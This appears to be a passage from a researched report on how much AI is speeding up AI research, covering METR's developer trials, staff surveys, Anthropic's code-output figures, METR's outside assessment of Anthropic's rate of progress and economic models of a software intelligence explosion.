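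A fixed list of problems also runs out. At the pace of the past six months, the remaining 68 problems in djbinder's top 100 would last about 13 months. After that, the number of new solutions would fall to zero, however capable the models had become. Good open problems are scarce, and Tao (2026) compares them to drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Anyone can pose endless new questions, such as the value of some distant digit of pi, but few would teach mathematicians anything.

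## How much AI speeds up researchers: trials, surveys and code counts

A laboratory's staff could be working much faster than before without public contests showing it. Several groups have therefore tried to measure the speed-up among researchers and programmers by timing them, asking them how much AI helps, or counting the code they write. None of these methods measures the rate of AI progress directly, because faster coding must first speed up research, which must then speed up AI progress, and some of the gain is lost at each step.

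Suppose a researcher spends half the week writing code and the other half planning experiments, interpreting results and talking to colleagues. If an AI tool makes the coding ten times faster, work that used to take ten hours takes five and a half, so the researcher is 1.8 times as fast (10/5.5). Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as fast. Amdahl's law describes this limit.

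The researcher also needs computing power for experiments, and the tool doesn't add any. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a rough formula for this step:

speed of software research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45

With no extra compute, an uplift of 1.8 makes software research about 1.39 times as fast. AI progress as a whole speeds up less, because some of it comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. If software accounts for two-thirds of progress, as Redwood Research tends to think, overall progress becomes about 1.26 times as fast (2/3 × 1.39 + 1/3).

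### Timing developers

METR (2026) has run two trials of AI coding tools. In the first, from February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

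The trial was small and tested the tools of early 2025. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* estimates that, if results varied as much as those of medical and economic trials do, repeat trials could have found anything from tasks taking 55 percent less time with AI to tasks taking 193 percent more. The slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects other developers' speed, even with the same tools. The developers' mistake about their own speed has had a more lasting influence, because it casts doubt on every survey that asks people how much AI helps them.

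METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The new developers took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more, so both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

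METR thinks these figures are probably too low because developers avoided working without AI. Some declined to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A few missing tasks like that can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. All ten take 38 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a speed-up of 1.9 times. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the results will show no speed-up.

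The tasks that developers did submit also had problems. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so it was unclear how much time to count for each task.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect, and estimated a speed-up of about 20 percent. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest "material acceleration", but the measured times alone don't establish that. The claim also rests partly on what developers told METR and on their reluctance to give up the tools. That reluctance shows that they value AI, but the developers in the first trial also believed that AI was helping them.

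### Comparing two models

In a later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR avoided some of these problems by giving every participant AI and the same task. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned people to either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to reduce the running time of a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

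The result compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either one makes a researcher than no AI. The hours are also human hours, so a model that works longer by itself could reduce them without finishing the job any sooner.

AI is also unusually good at making code run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a similar test in which Claude works alone to speed up the training of a small model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures don't represent speed-ups in real training, partly because they depend on how inefficient the starting code is. The difference between models would probably be smaller on work without such a clear score.

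*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compares two models in ordinary work. In June 2026, a US export ban made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on a bug-fixing benchmark. Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that projects accepted within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised that share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 4.3.

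The acceptance rate could hardly have shown a large benefit, because projects were already accepting more than 90 percent of changes. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95 percent were merged by the person who wrote them. Hua's count of completed pull requests is more informative. Across six model upgrades in 2026, developers who switched to the new model completed 2.4 percent more pull requests in the following week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9 percent fewer to 10.2 percent more. A large immediate jump in completed changes is therefore unlikely. But developers may have used the better models for larger or harder changes, which a count would miss, and a week is a short time to learn a new tool.

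### Asking the staff

Surveys are cheaper than trials and can cover models that a company hasn't released, but they are hard to interpret because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. METR (2026) distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before they had AI from uplift on the tasks they do now. The increase in the value of their work should fall between the two.

Suppose a researcher spends four days a week on ordinary work that AI doesn't speed up, and on the fifth day uses AI to build a data dashboard that would take ten days by hand. Measured on the tasks the researcher now does, the uplift is 2.8, because 14 days' work gets done in five. Without AI, the researcher would have spent the fifth day on ordinary work too, so there is no uplift on the tasks the researcher would have done without AI. If the dashboard is worth as much as a day and a half of ordinary work, the uplift in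 value is 1.1 (5.5/5).

In early 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately how much AI increased their speed and the value of their work. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

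METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff knew about the 2025 trial and lowered their estimates, which made them more accurate. The staff may instead have overcorrected, or AI may help less with the work they do.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on staff survey results to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In a review published in May, METR found that these results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and cited its own evidence that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative answer.

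METR's further objection to the risk report was that research could speed up considerably before AI automated all of it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

Anthropic ran a larger survey about Mythos Preview in March 2026. The median respondent among 130 employees from its research teams reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Redwood Research objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what the figure meant or how far the company believed it. Redwood prefers to measure how much faster everyone at the company would have to work, in meetings as well as in coding, for the company to do equally well without AI. It guessed that the uplift by that measure was about 1.55, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would put it closer to 1.5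 than to 4.

If Redwood's analysis had used a true uplift of 4, its median forecast for AI that automates coding would have shortened from four years to about 1.3 years.

Anthropic later explained that the poll had asked about output on the kinds of projects employees would have been working on regardless. If employees answered that question literally, the fourfold figure is their uplift on old tasks, and by METR's ordering their uplift in value should be at least as large. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, which would inflate the figure. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower than 4 because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

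### Eight times as much code

Anthropic has also published a count of the code its engineers merge, which doesn't depend on employees' impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged in May. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company also found that people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude produced it.

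Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that the figure still implies a researcher uplift of more than 2. The argument, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, begins with a standard economic formula:

research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with other work. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as much research.

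By Amdahl's law, making half the job eight times faster gives an uplift of only about 1.8. The two results differ because Amdahl's law assumes that code and other work are always needed in the same proportions. If the proportions were fixed, Anthropic's code output could at most have doubled, because the other half of the job would have taken as long as before. An eightfold rise means researchers now produce far more code for each unit of other work. Kwa infers that the extra code must be worth something to them, or they would spend their time differently.

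How much it is worth depends on the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. Kwa calculated the uplift for a range of values, keeping the rise in code output at eightfold:

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8.0× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

With a low elasticity, extra code soon loses its value, so researchers move their time to other work. They can produce eight times as much code only if AI has made coding enormously faster. With a high elasticity, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough. These effects almost cancel, so the uplift barely changes with the elasticity. The cancellation is a mathematical coincidence and is closest when output has risen by a factor of e², about 7.4.

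The result is much more sensitive to β. Kwa set it to one half because that was roughly the median of the values people said were reasonable. If researchers had spent a third of their time on coding, the basic formula would give an uplift of exactly 2, and a quarter would give 1.7.

The argument also requires a line of code to be as valuable as it was before AI. Kwa relaxed this assumption by supposing that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowered the estimated uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Also adjusting for the middle of that range lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8 and 2.1.

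Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the increase. Code output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the code, and rose to 8 times the old level within two quarters. Newer models don't seem to write much wordier code than the ones they replaced. But Kwa concedes that code could become bloated if researchers no longer have time to read it.

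The assumption that researchers spend their time sensibly is harder to defend. Kwa acknowledges that they may write extra code because it has become more fun. Even useful code can be worth much less than the labour it would once have required. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have happened without AI, so it didn't save the company four years of an engineer's time.

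Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5, but others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. For that increase, Kwa's basic formula gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which employees the average covers, since the figure would mean less for research if much of the increase came from employees who don't do research.

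The uplift could also be higher than Kwa estimates, because AI probably helps with more than code. If it made other work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.2. Anthropic has some evidence on one such activity, deciding what to try next. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive direction, and a separate copy of Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64 percent of them. But at moments chosen because the researcher had made a good decision, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may be useful as a second opinion for a researcher who is stuck, which is a smaller benefit than speeding up all of the researcher's decisions.

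### From uplift to the pace of progress

Ryan Greenblatt made one of the few estimates of how much faster engineering speeds up AI progress as a whole. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written in April before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, put the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. Greenblatt estimated a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress, because engineering is only part of research labour, research also needs computing power, and software is only part of AI progress.

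These are Greenblatt's best guesses, and the essay mostly states them without argument. It does explain why the engineering figure is much lower than many people's impressions. Some tasks now take a third to a tenth as much human time, but people have moved towards less valuable tasks that suit AI, and the code is often sloppier and less well understood.

Redwood Research's formula makes it possible to compare the other estimates of researcher uplift on the same basis:

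| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Speed of software research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research's guess | 1.55× | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| Median answer in Anthropic's poll | 4× | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Uplift needed to double AI progress | 5.3× | 2.5× | 2× |

Redwood's result matches Greenblatt's, but this is not independent confirmation, because Kwa credits the formula to Greenblatt.

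The formula is itself a guess, and Redwood considers exponents for labour between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, a researcher uplift of 4 would make AI progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast. Only the higher figure would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's safety threshold, so even a perfect measurement of researcher uplift wouldn't settle whether the company had reached the threshold.

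Published estimates of the uplift needed for a doubling differ too. Kwa estimates that an uplift of about 3.5 would double the speed of software research alone. Redwood's estimate of 5.3 also allows for progress from larger training runs, so it is the better comparison with Anthropic's threshold. Redwood reads the AI Futures Project's forecasting model as implying about 8. Anthropic said in April that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if it meant the poll's figure of 4. Redwood was very sceptical that so much would be needed. Kwa noted in July that Anthropic hadn't published its method for estimating the overall speed-up, though METR later examined confidential evidence on that speed-up for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

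## An outside assessment of one laboratory's rate of progress

Until late 2026, public evidence on how fast Anthropic was improving its models came mostly from Anthropic. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company to check that rate, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published its assessment on November 5.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

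### What METR could see

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data Anthropic offered. The list includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts of a future model's results. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also saw data on staff numbers and AI use.

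METR got better access than it had expected, but the access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore relied on scores from Anthropic's records for those models instead of running its own tests.

METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions and took no payment. It is funded by donations, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

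One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees. A laboratory can use a model in its research for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. A trend based on public launches leaves such a model out, even though the laboratory may already be using it to build the next one.

### Measured growth: 1.9, 1.4 or somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9

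The main published measurement uses the AECI, a single score that Anthropic fits to results on many benchmarks. METR estimated that the best scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or how to build the scale. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Such assumptions matter most when models score near the maximum, as Claude Mythos Preview already did on many of Anthropic's tests in April.

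Mowshowitz says that the unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a recent report on one of its Haiku models. They also make a lasting change of slope more plausible. With public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump in April and that scores then kept rising at the old pace, which was roughly Anthropic's own view in June.

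When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated how capable Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case 1.9 is too high because part of the later rise only corrects that error. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores a poor guide to how fast ability has grown.

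Catching up could also have contributed, since Anthropic used to trail on the public index, as Benjamin Todd noted in the spring. Brinsa also mentions that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

The benchmark trend alone would be a weak basis for "about twice". METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence that it could not publish.

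### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called this subjective estimate substantially uncertain. It was much more confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

Growth in training compute can explain an acceleration only if that growth has itself accelerated, because quadrupling compute every year raises scores by about the same amount each year. In the Rosetta Stone study, compute supplied roughly 0.25 of the 0.55 units that the best models gained each year. For compute alone to double the total yearly gain, its contribution would have to rise to 0.8 units, a little over three times as much, which would require compute to grow more than eightyfold a year (4^3.2) instead of fourfold. These figures are for the industry, not Anthropic, but they suggest why anyone with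 access to a company's compute records could rule this explanation out with some confidence.

Inputs other than training compute could also have grown faster. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. METR thought that causes other than AI had played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025, but that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

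Some of what staff told METR describes a mechanism. One researcher said that staff now test far more ideas. Implementing an idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened. Staff also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training, but most of the evidence concerns AI that assists people.

Staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls on the company's Slack. They voted with emoji reactions and said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. If the true uplift were 12, Redwood Research's formula would imply that AI progress was almost three times as fast, which is at the upper end of what METR considered unsurprising. But people have overestimated their own speed-up before, and an emoji poll gives them little reason to think carefully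 about what they would have done without AI.

The 80 percent share also means that AI's effect is smaller than the headline figure. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, the rate without AI would have been 1.2. AI would therefore be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7 (2/1.2). If the rate had risen only to 1.3, the factor would be about 1.2.

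### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them.

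Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but noted that some of the removed material was hard even to describe without revealing it.

Later accounts by people who read the public version make it possible to match METR's conclusions with what is missing:

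| METR's conclusion | Public support | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The AECI trend and its ranges | A wide range of other evidence of acceleration |
| AI is the main cause by October 2026 | Remarks from interviews, informal polls | METR's main reasons |
| No obvious bottleneck will stop further acceleration in the next year | The conclusion | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

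The public can see more about the size of the acceleration than about its cause or future, though the cause and future matter more for an intelligence explosion. Even the size is hard to reproduce, because the AECI relies mostly on internal benchmarks. Readers also can't convert the 1.9 into a rate of software progress, because the index rises with compute as well as software, and separating the two requires compute records like those METR saw.

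This leaves readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. The arrangement is still better than an ordinary company statement, because an outsider with no stake in the result has seen the evidence and identified the gaps. That makes a large misstatement by Anthropic less likely, but it doesn't protect against a mistake by METR, since nobody else can examine how METR weighed the evidence.

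Publishing everything might not have settled the question either. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. An outside specialist might estimate 1.4 or 2.5 from the same data.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare a public claim with the private reasoning behind it. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

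The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

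The public sentence accurately summarized the central estimate, but it was misleading because a reader would probably have imagined a number clearly below 2. The company's estimate was 1.97, almost exactly at its own threshold of 2, and the plausible range of 1.3 to 3 was far too wide to tell which side of the threshold the true value was on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

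The disagreement was narrower than the one over Anthropic's February report. In May, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected that report's conclusion about risk if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented. METR had also criticised the report for overlooking a kind of partial speed-up. By August, Anthropic was estimating that kind of speed-up, and the disagreement was about how it described the estimate.

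### Has the threshold been passed?

The week METR published its assessment, Anthropic disclosed in the registration document for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) says she thinks the company has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

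Anthropic's policy, as revised in July 2026, sets two conditions. The first is that Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The second, kept from the earlier version, is that the doubling is plausibly due to automation.

The condition about causes requires only plausibility, and METR's guess of 80 percent is well above that. The condition about speed is harder to judge because METR used a different baseline. It compared the past year with the average over the previous 19 months, while the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace had been 20 percent above that average, the measured 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Cotra's reading is reasonable if we accept METR's overall judgement of about 2 and treat the baselines as equivalent, but the published index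 figures don't establish it.

Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. The reasoning resembles Redwood Research's formula applied in reverse. Software progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, a range Cotra widens to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, AI would have to multiply research labour by the square of that, or about 4 to 9.

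The last step raises the figure again because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner. Each new improvement takes more work, while the human workforce grows no faster than before, so AI's contribution must keep rising just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months of this, the uplift may have to be about 10, and compares it to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day outside.

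Cotra notes that this result is surprisingly close to the staff's own figure of 12. The agreement is weak support, because the calculation depends on several rough assumptions and the staff's figure comes from emoji votes. The result also depends heavily on how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, as the 80 percent guess implies, the uplift required under Redwood Research's formula would be only about 3.5, compared with 5.3 for a full doubling. Neither figure includes Cotra's last step.

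Mowshowitz, the blogger who earlier attributed Mythos Preview's jump to its size, draws a similar conclusion about where events are heading. Mowshowitz writes that, on a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. The findings changed few of Mowshowitz's opinions because they matched what the companies had been saying.

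According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The evidence is more credible because it led people with low initial estimates to raise them, and they are less likely to have simply found what they were looking for.

### Doubts about the evidence

The most common criticism is that outsiders cannot check the case. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) stresses that the redactions keep the public from examining central data on causes, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Brinsa is more concerned about timing. If each model helps to build the next, outside oversight would have to happen during the delay between an advance inside the company and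 its disclosure.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thought they were worth accepting to get the assessment. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

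In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Ben Lorica (2026) calls the central finding significant but points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It is uncertain how well such results apply to more complex work. The same limit affects research, since an experiment can have a clear result and still leave a researcher unsure what to try next.

Anthropic's commercial position is another reason to treat the assessment with care. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company invited METR in while preparing for what could be the largest initial share sale ever. A company selling shares has an interest in appearing to improve quickly. But a finding that it may have crossed one of its own safety thresholds is mixed publicity, and Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down during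 the same weeks. METR controlled its own conclusions, so Anthropic's interests could have affected the result mainly through what it let METR see and publish. Nothing public suggests that they did, but the redactions make it impossible to rule out.

### From a faster rate to a loop

If METR is right, AI tools have already helped researchers write code sooner and made the models themselves improve faster, at least on tasks that someone can grade. Earlier evidence from trials, surveys and code counts could not show the faster improvement in models, because it measured only the researchers' output.

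Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. METR (2026) noted in July that some people apply the term to any feedback in which a model's abilities help improve models, while others reserve it for feedback above a certain strength. METR's assessment supports the claim that feedback exists, but it includes no published measurement of its strength.

Progress has sped up before without such a loop taking over, around the time reasoning models arrived in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that acceleration at 90 percent on its public index and 40 percent on METR's time horizon. The latest acceleration may have started in a similar way, since METR thinks other causes mattered in late 2025, although it thinks AI is sustaining the acceleration now.

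A doubled average is also compatible with very different paths. Suppose progress ran at twice the old rate throughout the year to October 2026, or started the year at the old rate and rose steadily to three times that rate. The average is twice the old rate in both cases, and the index gains the same amount. Over the following year, however, the steady pace would produce as much progress as two years at the old rate, while the rising pace, if it continued in a straight line, would produce as much as four.

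The strongest claim requires the intervals between models to shrink. They do so only on the rising path, and even there the cause could be something other than AI's contribution. Anthropic was still adding staff during the year, and any growth in its computing power for experiments would also have helped. The argument for a software explosion depends on progress continuing to accelerate after such additions stop. Cotra's point about easy improvements makes this condition hard to meet, because the pace would fall back towards the old one if AI's contribution stopped growing.

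Repeating the assessment in late 2027, with the same index and dates of internal use, could show whether the pace had stayed doubled or risen further. To attribute a further rise to the loop, METR would also need to know how much Anthropic's staff and experimental compute had grown in the meantime.

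## What economic models make of the measurements

To say whether a measured speed-up points towards an explosion, economists need a model of how research effort turns into progress. Most of them start from an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for growth in the whole economy, and put software efficiency where Jones had productivity:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ / A^β

Here A is software efficiency, R is current research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if λ is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

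Suppose efficiency has grown at a steady rate for several years. The right-hand side must then have stayed constant, so R^λ and A^β grew equally fast. Writing g for a yearly growth rate in logarithms, this means λ × g_R = β × g_A, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The returns to research effort are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. When growth is steady, this agrees with the definition based on cumulative effort, because cumulative and current effort grow at the same rate.

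Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the chips can run twice as many AI researchers whenever efficiency doubles, R is proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). Growth then speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. In principle, therefore, two growth rates from the years of human research are enough to predict whether automated research would accelerate.

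### Eth and Davidson's case for r above 1

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) collects estimates of r from several kinds of software. Epoch AI made all but the last of these estimates, measuring effort by the number of researchers in a field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by data needed | 1.6 |
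| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson give the most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of these to leading AI systems. They calculated the last figure themselves by comparing the median algorithm, which improved 28 percent a year on large problems, with American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew about 7 percent a year. They advise being especially cautious about this figure. Close to half of the algorithm families in the data had hardly improved, so the median sits near the edge of that group, and a slightly different sample could have put it near zero.

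Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates of r upwards. Better post-training and methods that let a finished model run faster multiply the gains from training efficiency, which might double r. New abilities that the efficiency figures miss might double it again. Applying both corrections in full to the image recognition estimate would give 5.6, but Eth and Davidson settle on a range of about 1 to 4. They note that this would not be unusual, since Davidson had earlier estimated an r of about 7 for computer hardware and 5 for the chips used in AI.

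All this history comes from years when researchers' computing power was growing. To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson halve their range to about 0.5 to 2. They chose the size of this adjustment by judgement rather than calculation, and it puts the lower half of the range below the threshold.

They give several reasons for not cutting further. Efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. If a laptop could train a model of GPT-3's size, every researcher with one could experiment at that scale. Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant AI labour could catch bugs before an experiment starts, stop the experiment once the result is clear, and move to areas such as prompting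 that need few large experiments.

The laptop argument works only if the useful size of an experiment stays the same. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the best current model, better software doesn't help, because it improves the best model as much as it improves the experiments.

Training time might also slow the loop, since developers may need months to train each new generation of models. Eth and Davidson answer that a laboratory can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. With a 30-fold gain, for example, it could finish training in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. They expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent one.

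### What counts as research effort

The results depend heavily on the choice of inputs. After the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year (a logarithmic rate of about 0.85), while its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year (a rate of about 1.3). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists similar public estimates, with staff at leading laboratories growing two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips growing 3.3-fold.

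If software efficiency triples each year, its logarithmic growth rate is 1.1. Counting only labour as effort gives an r of 1.1/0.85, or about 1.3, which is enough for an explosion.

But laboratories also use chips for experiments. Suppose research effort is a weighted product of the two inputs, with a weight of two-thirds on compute:

R = compute^(2/3) × labour^(1/3)

Effort then grew at 2/3 × 1.3 + 1/3 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year, so r is about 0.96, close to the threshold. But only labour would grow during the explosion, so doubling the number of AI researchers would multiply effort by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The loop's effective return is therefore a third of 0.96, or about 0.3.

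The result also depends on the rate of software progress. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, a logarithmic rate of 2.3.

| What counts as effort | r if efficiency grows threefold a year | r if it grows tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Labour only | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Labour and compute, with both growing | 1.0 | 2.0 |
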